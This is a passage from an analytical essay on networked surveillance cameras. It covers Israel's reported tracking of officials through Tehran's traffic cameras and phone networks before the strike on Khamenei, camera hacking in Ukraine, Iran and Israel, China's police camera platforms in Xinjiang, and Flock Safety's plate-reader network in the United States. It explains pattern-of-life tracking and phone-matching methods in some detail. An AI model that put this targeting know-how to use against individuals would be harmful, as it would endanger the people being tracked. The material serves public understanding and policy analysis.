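The estimate so far assumes that every camera's video can be accessed, but most home cameras are behind routers that block outside connections. SecurityWeek's *40,000 Security Cameras Exposed to Remote Hacking* reports that the security company Bitsight found just over 40,000 cameras whose live video anyone could open in a browser or video player, about one in 30,000 of the world's total. In Security Magazine, John Gallagher of the security vendor Viakoo called such numbers "very underestimated" and pointed out that 1% of a billion cameras would be 10 million. His 1% is an illustration, but he is probably right that many more cameras have security weaknesses than are openly viewable.

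Gaining access through the manufacturer is easier. A camera behind a router usually contacts its maker's servers so that the owner can watch from a phone, and whoever controls those servers can often watch too. In 2021 hackers used an administrator's login at the American company Verkada to access about 150,000 of its customers' cameras, nearly four times as many as Bitsight found. This route suits a manufacturer, or a state that can give it orders. It fails if the camera encrypts its video so that only the owner can view it.

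The cameras also differ in how they compress video, label it and keep time. Many professional models follow a shared standard, but home brands mostly use their own formats, so the system's developers would have to write and maintain software for each brand. Battery-powered doorbells sleep until something moves, and continuous streaming would soon drain them.

More computing also can't change where a camera points. People installed these cameras to watch a till, a front door or a sleeping baby, and many show mainly the tops of heads. At night, cheap cameras switch to infrared light, which reaches perhaps ten or twenty metres and produces images without the colours that help re-identification. Rain, dirt and spiders' webs cover lenses for weeks before anyone cleans them.

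Most of the Earth's land has no cameras. If each of the 1.2 billion cameras shows 500 square metres clearly enough to make out a person, and no two overlap, they cover 0.4% of it. They cover a much larger share of what people do, because they are installed where people live and shop, but this coverage is very uneven. Comparitech found 3,512 public cameras in Dhaka, a city of nearly 25 million. New cameras in such places would often lack a good connection. ITU (2026) reports that 2 billion people are offline and that 5G reaches 4% of the population in low-income countries, compared with 86% in rich ones.

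## Tehran's traffic cameras and the killing of Ali Khamenei

Watching one city takes far less computing and bandwidth than watching the world, and Israel appears to have done it in Tehran. On the morning of 28 February 2026, Israeli jets fired as many as 30 precision munitions at a compound near Tehran's Pasteur Street and killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times, gives the fullest account of the preparations. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Israel had for years had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras, and sent the encrypted images to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel.

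### From a parking space to an air strike

One camera was especially useful because it showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials liked to park their own cars. Software used the images and other data to build a file on each guard, with his address, working hours, route to work and, most importantly, the official he usually protected.

The United States and Israel had been planning an attack on Iran for months. They adjusted the plan when the CIA and Israeli intelligence learned that Khamenei would meet senior officials at his offices that Saturday morning. Once a war began, Iranian leaders would probably go underground, and Khamenei had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not reach. Donald Trump gave the order at 3:38 on Friday afternoon in Washington, just after midnight in Tehran.

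American cyber attacks then disrupted Iranian communications. Israel also interfered with parts of about a dozen mobile phone masts near Pasteur Street, so that anyone who called the bodyguards to warn them would hear a busy signal.

### How a pattern of life is built

Each guard's file described his pattern of life, meaning his daily routine. A leader who travels in closed cars between guarded buildings is hard to observe directly, but his guards are easier to track because they drive to work like other commuters.

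Suppose a camera near the compound shows the same car parking at about 6:50 on several mornings. Software can search other cameras' images for its number plate and work out the route from the order in which they recorded it. The last camera the car passes in the evening roughly shows where the driver lives. After a few weeks, the times show his shifts.

Phone data can then identify the driver. A mobile network records which mast each phone is using, and The Irish Times reports that Israel had penetrated Iran's networks deeply. Suppose 2,000 phones enter the area within the same 15 minutes as the car, and each unrelated phone has a 5% chance of doing so again on any other day the car arrives. After three more arrivals, the expected number of unrelated phones that match every time is 2,000 × 0.05³, or 0.25, so the phone that still matches is probably the driver's. The phones of colleagues on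 the same shift would match too, so the software also has to compare where the phones are at night.

The phone's call records supply a list of contacts. Israel analysed billions of data points with social network analysis, a mathematical method that treats people as points and their contacts as lines between them. The Israelis used it to find people who mattered more than their rank suggested. The exact measures are secret, but a standard one is betweenness, which the sociologist Linton Freeman defined in 1977:

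B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest chains of contacts that link people s and t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. The sum covers every pair of other people. If one adjutant is the only link between two groups of ten, he is on every chain between them and scores 100, even if he makes only two calls a day.

When the files show whom each guard protects, the guards' movements reveal the leader's. Suppose the leader is in his office on half of all mornings, and one of his drivers turns up on 95% of those mornings and 10% of the others. Seeing the driver raises the probability that the leader is there from 50% to 90%. A second driver with the same habits would raise it to 99% if the two acted independently. But they follow the same rota, so a late change of plan could make both misleading at once, a weakness that a source inside the building would not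 have.

A pattern of life also makes departures from routine easier to notice. An Israeli intelligence official told the Financial Times, "We knew Tehran like we know Jerusalem", and added that someone who knows a city that well notices a single thing out of place.

### What automation changed

A thousand cameras produce 24,000 hours of video a day. Watching it all would take 3,000 analysts, each watching one screen for eight hours, and most would see only traffic. An intelligence service without software therefore had to choose a few people and places to watch in advance. With stored images and a program that can search them, the service can pick a guard today and look up where he went last month.

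*Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, reports that teams of analysts once took weeks or months to sift large amounts of video, and that AI can now do it in real time. An analyst can type a keyword and get matching footage almost immediately. Schneier told Kang and Mednick that after someone had hacked the cameras, people used to do the real work of finding the person. Israel had to get visual confirmations and weed out false ones to track a target, until software took over much of that work in recent years, according to The Irish Times.

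It is unclear how much of this software was AI in the current sense. The Irish Times' later article *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026) says the war exposed how AI can be used to target enemies, but the original investigation mentions only "complex algorithms" and social network analysis. Number-plate readers and betweenness predate language models by decades. An intelligence service with older tools and good access could have built most of these files, though it would probably have needed more people to check them.

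Israel may have copied only some of the video. At 2 megabits a second each, a thousand cameras would send 2 gigabits a second out of the country day and night, and Iranian technicians would probably have noticed. Sending a small image from each camera every ten seconds would take only 40 megabits a second in total. That is much easier to hide, and the images would still show when someone usually parks.

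### What people still did

Three of the scenario's four parts were present to some degree. Israel had access to most of a city's traffic cameras and to its phone networks. It combined their data into information about particular people. It could also act through the phone networks, because its access to the masts let it delay warnings as well as track phones. The fourth part, computing on the devices themselves, appears in none of the accounts. The analysis apparently ran on Israeli servers, where an intelligence service has all the processors it needs.

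The operation also relied on people. Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers, working independently, to confirm with high certainty that the target is at the location and who is with him. Pilots flew the jets. More than half a dozen current and former Israeli intelligence officials told the Financial Times that killing Khamenei was a political decision and not simply a technological achievement.

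The technology may still have influenced that decision. Sima Shine, a former Mossad official, said that Israel's intelligence successes had created an appetite for more. In her account, Israel had long treated the killing of enemy heads of state as off limits, even when it had penetrated their circles, and the Hamas attack of October 2023 changed that. A government that can find a leader at any hour has to decide repeatedly whether to kill him. The two-officer rule checks whether the target is really there, but it doesn't limit how often the government faces that decision or address whether the killing is wise.

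The checks on less prominent targets may have been less thorough. The Irish Times describes the intelligence effort as an assembly line that produces targets, and says failure was not an option for a target as valuable as Khamenei. An officer who has to confirm dozens of names a day has less time to check each file for errors, such as the software confusing two colleagues on the same shift.

### How much the cameras contributed

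Nobody has published a document, an image from the cameras or a named participant's account of how Israel used them. The claim relies on four unnamed sources, two who spoke to the Financial Times and two who spoke to the Associated Press. Of the Associated Press's sources, one was an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and the other had heard a briefing about it. Their accounts closely match those in the Financial Times, including the detail about the parked cars. The accounts may match because they are accurate, or because the two newsrooms spoke to some of the same people.

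The sources may also have had reasons to exaggerate. If Iranian officials believe that Israel has access to every street camera, they will distrust their own equipment and move about less. Crediting cameras also draws attention away from human informers, who could be caught and executed. In *Connected cameras*, written for the French data protection authority, Chatellier (2026) is suitably careful, writing only that Israeli services "are also believed to have" used the cameras.

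Iranian statements support the general claim. Five months before the strike, Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said, "All the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel." According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used Tehran's cameras during the June 2025 war to locate a meeting of Iran's top security council, which it bombed, injuring the president. Iranian politicians have no obvious reason to publicize Israeli successes, although they may have reason to blame the people who run the cameras.

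The case that cameras were decisive is much weaker. The sources themselves described the cameras as one of hundreds of streams of intelligence. On the day, hacked cameras and phone networks indicated that the meeting was on schedule and that senior officials were on their way. The CIA also had a human source, which The Irish Times calls more concrete. The Swedish news agency TT reports in Ålandstidningen's *Spelet bakom attacken* (2026) that the CIA had tracked Khamenei for months. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, who had been in the compound minutes before the explosion, admitted in Kikar HaShabbat's *הייתי שם* (2026) that the intelligence breach was still open in July. He said the enemy knew in real time where the most senior officials were and when they would meet. A street camera can show people arriving for a meeting, but finding out when a future meeting will happen requires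 a person, an intercepted message or a very regular habit.

Khamenei also made himself easier to find. Unlike Hassan Nasrallah, the Hezbollah leader whom Israel killed in a Beirut bunker in 2024, he did not live in hiding. The address of his offices was publicly known, so Israel mainly needed to know when he would be there.

The cameras probably mattered most in the years before the strike, when they helped Israel learn who guarded whom, and again at the end, when they helped check what the human source had reported. Amit Assa, a former colonel in Israel's domestic security service, told Kang and Mednick that seeing a face on a screen helps a commander decide to strike. Israel might have managed with a reliable informer and no cameras, but the cameras alone seem less likely to have been enough.

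### A network built to watch Iranians

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest. The latest wave ended in January 2026, when the authorities killed many thousands of people. Cameras in the metro use facial recognition to find women without a headscarf. NoonPost reports that in 2023 the authorities sent nearly a million text messages about headscarf violations and fined vehicle owners.

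This network made officials' movements visible to anyone who broke in. Conor Healy of the surveillance research publication IPVM called it ironic that a system meant to secure authoritarian rule may expose the rulers to their killers. The cameras can record bodyguards as well as protesters, and the state has little chance of keeping its officials out of the footage because they use the same streets.

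Joining the cameras together also saved the intruder work. A city's control centre normally has a map of its cameras, which someone who broke into ten thousand privately owned cameras would have to make. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* quotes the security researcher Matt Brown, who suspects that Tehran's cameras were on a private network with no direct connection to the internet. He says that getting into such a network is the hard part, but that the cameras inside often have no passwords because the designers assumed no enemy would get that far. Brown was guessing about Iran, and it is still not known how Israel got in.

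An intruder may get analysis as well as pictures. Some cameras send out a numerical description of each face along with the video, which lets a computer identify people even when the picture is grainy. If Tehran's cameras do this, whoever taps them could also receive the data that Iran uses to identify women without a headscarf. Because the cameras would have already done this processing, the intruder, like the owner, would need less computing power to identify people.

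Iran had plenty of warning that its cameras could be hacked. In 2021 an exile group leaked camera footage from Evin prison, and in 2022 another group said it had hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran. Sanctions made repairs harder by leaving Iran with older systems and pirated copies of Windows. The government also had a strong reason to leave the cameras on, because it was using them against its own population.

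Better security would have helped, and a richer state might have kept Israel out for longer, but it would still have had to trust everyone who had a login. Paul Marrapese, a security engineer who has studied camera flaws since 2019, points out that one insider is enough to compromise even a network with no connection to the internet. An insider can give away more when more cameras are on the same network.

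### Hacked cameras in Ukraine and along its supply routes

Armies also use scattered private cameras, though these are less convenient for an intruder than a city network. On 2 January 2024, Russia attacked Kyiv with missiles while its intelligence services watched through two hacked cameras, according to Ukraine's security service, the SSU. Residents had put up one on a balcony to watch the surroundings and the other to watch a car park. The hackers changed the balcony camera's angle and streamed its video on YouTube. The Russians used the pictures, which showed air defences at work and the location of important infrastructure, to prepare and correct their strikes.

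Ukrainian hackers have hijacked cameras as well, according to beSpacific's *From Iran to Ukraine, everyone’s trying to hack security cameras*.

The best official evidence concerns the routes by which Western aid reaches Ukraine. *Russian GRU Cyber Actors Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Tech Companies* (May 2025) announced a joint advisory by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners on a campaign by unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. From March 2022, the unit's servers tried factory passwords and other likely guesses on large numbers of cameras. A successful attempt returned a snapshot and technical details such as the resolution. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81% of the attempts were in Ukraine, 9.9% in Romania and 4% in Poland, with most of the rest in Hungary and Slovakia.

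These are attempts, and the advisory does not say how many succeeded. It says the unit probably used cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations to follow the aid. The unit also broke into transport companies' systems and looked for shipping records, which listed train numbers, routes and cargo. Someone with both the records and the camera feeds could combine them to learn what a train was carrying and when it crossed the border.

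### Iranian hackers and Israeli cameras

Iran used hacked cameras largely to see where its missiles had landed. Israeli censors kept this information from being broadcast during the war of June 2025, and Bloomberg's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025) reports that Iran tapped private cameras to get it. A missile crew that can see where one missile hit can correct its aim for the next. Chatellier notes that street cameras also show details that are hard to see from above, such as a building's entrance or the guards in front of it.

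Some of the hacking targeted individuals. The Jerusalem Post reports that Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said Iran had hacked road and parking cameras that June to follow prominent Israelis. In March 2026 he said hackers were trying to reach security personnel and their families, according to CTech's *Israel thwarts Iranian cyber campaign targeting security personnel*. Iran was evidently attempting what Israel had done in Tehran, though with far less access.

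The attempts surged from 28 February, the day Khamenei died, according to Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026). They were aimed at two makes of camera in Israel, four Gulf states and Cyprus, all of which also experienced Iranian missile activity. The company had seen smaller, more targeted activity in Israel and Qatar in mid-January. If such activity regularly precedes attacks, defenders could treat it as a warning, but one case is not enough to show that it does.

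The directorate found more than 40 hacked cameras in the first days of the war, according to Ynetnews' *Iran trying to hack hundreds of thousands of Israeli security cameras*. Marrapese's 2026 scan found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds worldwide that attackers could exploit, about seventy times as many as Bitsight had counted.

### What the authorities did

Ukraine took the most drastic steps. By January 2024 the SSU had blocked about 10,000 cameras that Russia could have used to direct missiles. It asked owners to stop streaming online and citizens to report streams they found. People who publish footage of air defences or strike damage can face up to twelve years in prison. Gulf states also banned residents from filming Iranian strikes, and the United Arab Emirates arrested dozens of people for sharing videos. Such bans keep some information from the enemy, but also from the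 public. Kang and Mednick note that the Gulf governments were partly protecting their reputations.

Israel relied mainly on owners to secure their cameras. AFP's *Israel says Iran hacked security cameras* (2026) reports that the directorate was alerting hundreds of owners and asked the public to change passwords and install updates. The directorate also helped the poultry farmer near the Lebanese border secure his camera and point it away from the soldiers. During the previous war, a former official had told people on the radio to change their passwords or switch off their cameras.

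The joint advisory on the GRU recommends replacing cameras that no longer get updates, turning off remote access where nobody needs it, and putting the rest behind a firewall that accepts only approved connections. This is good advice for a railway company with technical staff, but few shopkeepers will follow it. Manufacturers could probably achieve more by selling cameras that don't work until the owner sets a new password.

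Russia went further after the killing of Khamenei by shutting down at least part of a surveillance system that protected Vladimir Putin, The Irish Times reported in June 2026. Switching cameras off stops even an undetected intruder from watching through them, but the owner loses the pictures too.

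## China's police camera networks

China was extending the world's largest surveillance system while Russia was switching off part of its own. China has roughly 700 million cameras, many of which belong to shops and households. Its police forces have spent about twenty years connecting cameras to one another and to records. This is the biggest attempt at sensor fusion by any state.

### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

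Skynet, which began in 2005, put police cameras along streets and in stations, mainly in cities. Sharp Eyes, which followed in 2015, was meant to reach villages and link cameras that different offices already had. The central government sets the goals for both programs, but thousands of local offices buy their own equipment, and neither program is a single network with one control room. Most of these offices are police bureaus, and about a tenth are Communist Party bodies.

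Much of what outsiders know about the two programmes comes from public tenders. In 2020 ChinaFile, an online magazine, analysed about 76,000 procurement notices. In one, officials in Xiqiao, a southern town of 300,000 people, planned to install 300 facial recognition cameras at the doors of restaurants, grocery shops, kindergartens, cinemas and a martial arts gym. Other notices were for systems that raise an alert when a car enters a town for the first time. Two counties in Gansu wanted a daily risk score for everyone the cameras recorded.

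The name Sharp Eyes comes from Mao Zedong, who said that the people have sharp eyes when he urged them to root out neighbours opposed to socialism, according to AP's *From beaches to ski slopes, photos show how cameras keep watch*. In Pingyi, a county in Shandong that tried Sharp Eyes early, residents got television boxes that let them watch the street cameras at home and summon the police with a button. South China Morning Post's *China's Sharp Eyes surveillance system puts the security focus on public shaming* describes a village in Sichuan where a loudspeaker broadcast a man's name after he set fire to a pile of rubbish.

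The government wanted cameras to cover 100% of "key public spaces" by 2020, a much smaller area than the whole country. According to Radio Free Asia's *China Aims For Near-Total Surveillance, Including in People’s Homes* (2018), officials in Sichuan reported more than 40,000 cameras in over 14,000 villages, or about three per village.

### How the Xinjiang platform selects people

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform covers Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. The regional police run it, and a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it. It collects data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and Wi-Fi sniffers, which record the identifying numbers of nearby phones. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including a person's blood type. The national identity card number links these records.

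Officials receive the platform's instructions through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy and hired a Berlin security company to take it apart. The result, Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, shows how an ordinary event can lead to a police investigation:

1. A record differs from what the platform expects. A phone drops off the network, or a household uses more electricity than usual. At a petrol station, where cameras read number plates and drivers must swipe their identity cards, the card does not match the car's registered owner.
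2. The platform sends an alert to an official, with the person's details and, for example, the meter reading or the car's last known location.
3. The official questions the person and picks an explanation from a menu. For electricity, the choices include new appliances, renovation, being a farmer, and "no explanation".
4. The official notes whether the person seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. Some forms also ask for bank accounts, relatives and any use of 51 listed internet tools, among them WhatsApp.
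5. Relatives can become the subject of new alerts. One category covers people whose relative has simply got a new phone number.

The platform can also send officers at checkpoints instructions to collect information from someone, hold them for questioning or arrest them at once. A man whom the report calls Alim could move freely for a week after police released him from detention, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him they updated the list every day and he should avoid public places.

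Hardly any of this requires AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to consist of simple "if a, then b" rules, although its researchers saw only the app and not the central computers. A rule about electricity use will flag anyone who buys a heater. Such crude rules are dangerous because of how the authorities respond to them. According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. The authorities detained about two thirds of them, sending 15,683 to what the government called education and training, which in practice meant internment camps, and putting another 706 in criminal detention.

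The authorities presented the platform as a defence against terrorism, and Xinjiang had suffered deadly attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi. But most of the behaviour the platform flags has no clear connection with terrorism.

The platform also depends on a lot of human work. Since 2014 the regional government has sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, and one official described colleagues whose eyes were red from trying to keep up with the alerts. The app monitors the officials too, scoring them on how well they complete their tasks. The platform's data seem to have a gap, because when a phone or card disappears from the records, the official can choose "left Xinjiang" as the reason. A platform linked to police systems in other provinces would presumably already have that information.

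### Seven minutes in Guiyang

In December 2017 the BBC reporter John Sudworth let the police in Guiyang, a city in south-west China, try to find him. They found him in about seven minutes. The BBC posted a film of the test on 10 December, and news outlets around the world covered it. The Next Web described it as an attempt to evade 170 million cameras, but only the cameras in Guiyang could have helped the police find him.

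*China's Skynet Project 'catches' BBC correspondent in minutes*, an article by Sun for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that the police photographed Sudworth before he set off. He passed several cameras on a footbridge and went into the railway station. The police matched their photograph to a picture from the station's security check.

The test therefore showed that one city's police could quickly find a man when they had a fresh photograph, knew he was about to appear, and saw him walk through a station checkpoint. It did not measure how well they would do with an old photograph, a hat and face mask, thousands of wanted people at once, or a suspect in another province. Xu Zhiyong, a well-known civil rights lawyer, evaded police for nearly two months before his arrest in February 2020, mostly by not using a mobile phone. He still went out to eat and exercise, and nobody outside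 the police knows whether a camera led to his arrest.

State media have made much larger claims for Skynet, including that it can scan the whole population in one second with 99.8% accuracy. Private Internet Access' *China’s Sharp Eyes CCTV surveillance program redefines the Neighborhood Watch* quotes Dahlia Peterson, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that such claims ignore "glaring technical limitations". Even with 99.8% accuracy, each scan of 1.4 billion people would produce 2.8 million mistakes.

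### Thousands of separate buyers

The approximately 22,000 contracts that ChinaFile examined had more than 8,500 buyers. The police alone had at least six large databases, which were not necessarily connected, and no database held the whole country's surveillance data. A good local system could lose track of someone who crossed a county line. Many cameras were also ordinary. In 2019, Chongxin County in Gansu sought nearly 400 new cameras, but its notice listed only five as suitable for facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple that attracts tourists.

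Procurement notices record what officials wanted or bought, but they don't show whether the equipment was installed or works, and they leave out secret purchases. They do show that officials knew about the gaps and were trying to close them. Beijing, for instance, ordered a platform to share video from 200,000 cameras across government departments, with room for a million, and to store the video for at least 30 days. At 2 megabits a second per camera, 30 days of video from 200,000 cameras would fill about 4,300 hard disks of 30 terabytes each, which is well within a capital city's budget.

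Chinese authorities were already combining phone scanners with face cameras and fingerprint databases by 2019, Mozur and Krolik (2019) reported in the *New York Times* article *A Surveillance Net Blankets China’s Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers*. Three years later, the newspaper studied more than 100,000 bidding documents. It found that police chose camera sites to collect as much facial data as possible and also wanted cameras inside residential buildings, karaoke lounges and hotels (quoted in Slashdot, *How China's Expanding Surveillance Allows the State to Tighten Its Grip*).

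Even so, the bureaucracy remains fragmented. Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei of the RAND Corporation write in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026) that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that does the work. They call AI "a workaround, not a restructuring". This seems plausible. A language model can read reports from two offices that use different forms, so the offices have less need to agree on one, but it can't make either office share its reports.

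Computing is probably the smaller obstacle. Analysing images from all 700 million cameras would take about 350,000 H100 processors, estimated by the same method as the worldwide figure. Renting them would cost less than $8 billion a year.

### Whether the cameras reduce protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that facial recognition helps the government keep control. According to ScienceBlog, the economists combined data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with data on nearly three million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras.

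Finding out whether the purchases worked is harder. Police buy the software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though cameras cause protests. The economists used the weather to get around this. Some weather makes it easier for crowds to gather, and the police have no influence over it. In simplified form, their test is

unrest = β₁W + β₂(W × A) + other factors,

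where W measures how favourable the weather is to protest and A is the amount of facial recognition the local police had bought by the previous quarter. The number β₁ gives the effect of the weather where the police have none of this software, and β₂ gives the change in that effect as they acquire more. Beraja and colleagues found that β₂ was negative, so favourable weather produced less unrest where the police had more of the software. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference. Police forces that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer officers afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

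The design is clever, but one weakness is that it measures unrest using a database of news reports. If police with better technology also keep more protests out of the news, the method would count that as fewer protests. Police who buy facial recognition may also be improving in other ways. The economists do not conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Events since then suggest that cameras are better for tracing protesters than for preventing protests. In November 2022, cameras did not stop crowds in many cities from demonstrating against pandemic restrictions, and some protesters called for Xi to resign. Over the following days, police used faces and phone locations to trace participants, *The New York Times* reported. Fear of being traced may deter the next protest, which would fit the economists' result.

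The study also found that two years after a first police contract that followed local unrest, companies were producing nearly 50% more software, including products for ordinary customers. Unrest leads to purchases, which pay for better software, which helps to suppress unrest. This cycle is one reason some people fear that AI could make a dictatorship last.

### New models and police robots

Older surveillance software looks for things its developers chose in advance, such as number plates. A model that handles both images and text can search for whatever an officer types, such as "a man with a red suitcase". Hikvision, the largest Chinese camera maker, began selling recorders with this kind of search in 2025.

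Police and censors also use language models. ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025), from an Australian institute that gets much of its funding from governments, describes how these models are used to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent in advance. CNN singled out systems for predicting demonstrations and monitoring prisoners' moods, though the existence of such systems does not show that their predictions are accurate.

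*The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that exhibitors at a trade fair in Beijing showed cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". A camera can estimate a pulse from slight changes in skin colour, but the claim about motivation is more doubtful. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that facial movements were not a reliable guide even to basic emotions such as anger. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes a robot dog at another fair that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife at it. Its makers trained it to respond on its own to more than 200 situations, so it can act on what it senses, at least at short range.

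A Chinese law in force since mid-2026 requires local governments to detect and report risks to "ethnic unity" early. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that AI cannot yet do this well in minority languages. The commercial models tested for their article would write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian, although the law requires companies to police such content.

Hong Kong switched on facial recognition across its police camera network on 16 November 2026. The police told Zhao (2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*) that they would keep personal data for at most six months and that officers would review anything the system flagged. They said the system was for fighting crime, finding missing children and protecting national security. National security is a very broad purpose in a city that has jailed opposition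 politicians for national security offences.

### Exports

*Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a summary of the Australian report that calls China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found such technology from Chinese companies in 63 countries and from American companies in 32. *AI-tocracy* found that winning a contract after unrest tripled a company's chance of starting to export. AP found that American companies had largely designed and built China's own surveillance system.

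The buyer of an exported camera system decides how to use it, and its uses can expand. Chinese companies built a network of about 4,300 cameras in Ecuador for the emergency services. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the video also went to the country's domestic intelligence agency.

Exporting cameras would bring China closer to sensing the whole world only if it could watch through them. Manufacturers' servers and software updates make this possible in principle, and the United States has blocked approval of new Hikvision equipment because of such fears. There is little public evidence that it happens. In 2020 Reuters reported that suspected Chinese hackers had copied camera footage from the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, but a break-in at one site does not show that exported cameras routinely send data to Beijing.

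### Leaks

China has also had trouble securing the data it collects. In 2019 the Dutch researcher Victor Gevers found an open database belonging to SenseNets, a facial recognition company. It held the names and identity card numbers of more than 2.5 million people, and 6.7 million locations from a single day, many of them in Xinjiang. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered records on a billion people, apparently from the Shanghai police, for ten bitcoin, then about $200,000. For more than a year, anyone who found the right web page could have read those records without a password.

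Insiders also sell data. In 2024 the security company SpyCloud reported that people with access to government and company databases were selling look-ups of individuals on Telegram. A foreign intelligence service could buy the same look-ups, and after Tehran, Chinese officials have good reason to worry about this.

### Rules, crime and public opinion

China's first rules specifically on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), organisations generally need a person's consent and may not make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. The rules ban facial recognition cameras in hotel rooms, public toilets and changing rooms. Anyone who holds the facial data of at least 100,000 people must register with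 the authorities. The law firm Hunton (2025) notes that the rules exempt research and the training of algorithms.

These rules give people real protection against a landlord or a shop but much less against the police, because cameras are allowed in public places when public security requires them. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, also helped issue the rules and helps enforce them.

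The government justifies its camera networks mainly on safety grounds. In *AI-empowered safety* (2026), the state magazine *Beijing Review* reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and calls AI a main reason the country is getting safer. China has little violent crime, but the article does not compare places with more and less AI, so the cameras' share of the fall is unknown. The police also count the cases themselves and have an interest in a low total.

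Many Chinese people believe facial recognition improves safety but still dislike being tracked. In 2019 a Beijing research centre surveyed about 6,000 people online. About two thirds agreed that facial recognition had made places such as stations and campuses safer, while 57% worried about their movements being tracked and 80% worried about poor data security. McGregor (2020) adds that 74% would rather identify themselves in another way. In a survey that Genia Kostka and colleagues published in 2021, 67% of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition, compared with 38% of Germans. Both surveys reached only internet users, and some people in China may hesitate to criticise the police. The answers about data security are easier to trust, because a leak can be the fault of a company as well as the state.

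## Flock Safety and Ring: camera networks run by companies in the United States

Police in the United States can search a network of roadside cameras that reaches every state except Hawaii, although the country has no counterpart to Skynet. Flock Safety, a private company in Atlanta, built the network by selling automated number-plate readers to one customer at a time. It started in 2017 by selling to housing associations that wanted to know which cars had been in the street during a burglary. Police forces later became its main customers, and shops and universities also buy the cameras.

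### Thousands of small purchases

A Flock camera costs roughly $3,000 a year, so a small town can rent a dozen for less than the salary of one officer. The town council usually debates whether the cameras would help catch car thieves. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Marlow (2026, *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*) of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against the cameras, said that a national network formed without the country noticing because Flock mostly sold to local police departments one by one.

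Sharing turns these purchases into one network. A police force can share its cameras with neighbouring forces, across its state or across the country. A force that wants to use Flock's national search has to let other forces search its own cameras. Each new member makes the search more useful, which gives other forces a stronger reason to join.

*Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an officer in Norcross, Georgia, used a phone to search 6,098 camera networks. A network is generally one customer's cameras. No legislature voted to let a town police force search that many networks.

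### The size of the network

Flock told reporters in the summer of 2026 that it had more than 120,000 cameras. In September, *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* (Mazurov, 2026) reported 170,000 cameras and 130,000 other devices, based on a map that the security researcher Joshua Michael had made from Flock's records.

The lower figure is probably right. DeFlock The USA's *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) points out that Michael's data include devices that Flock had only planned or had already removed. Without them, 123,638 plate readers remain. DeFlock The USA's correction is more believable because the group campaigns against the cameras, and the larger number would have helped its case. Volunteers who log the cameras they see in the street had independently found 115,062. The records date from December 2025, some months before Flock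 gave its figure.

They also show that Flock sells much more than plate readers:

| Device | In service | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plate readers | 123,638 | Photograph passing vehicles |
| Wing | 34,031 | Connects cameras the customer already has |
| Picard | 21,817 | Processes data on site |
| Raven | 15,807 | Listens for sounds such as gunshots |
| Condor | 13,231 | Records and streams video |
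| TalkDown | 725 | Lets an operator speak through a loudspeaker |
| Drones and their equipment | 84 | Provide a view from the air |

DeFlock The USA notes that councils often argued about cameras without learning that microphones were part of the same purchase.

The plate readers make more than 20 billion scans a month, or about 57 for every person in the country, according to Marlow. Each camera averages about 5,400 scans a day. If each scan produced a 100-kilobyte image, the whole network would send about 6 gigabits a second, while continuous video from the same cameras would take about 250. Flock can cover a country cheaply because its cameras mainly send still pictures of passing vehicles.

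There is no up-to-date public total for customers or searches. Flock said in 2025 that it had about 5,000 police customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected logs of 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025, or about 40,000 a day.

### Searching for a car or a person in ordinary words

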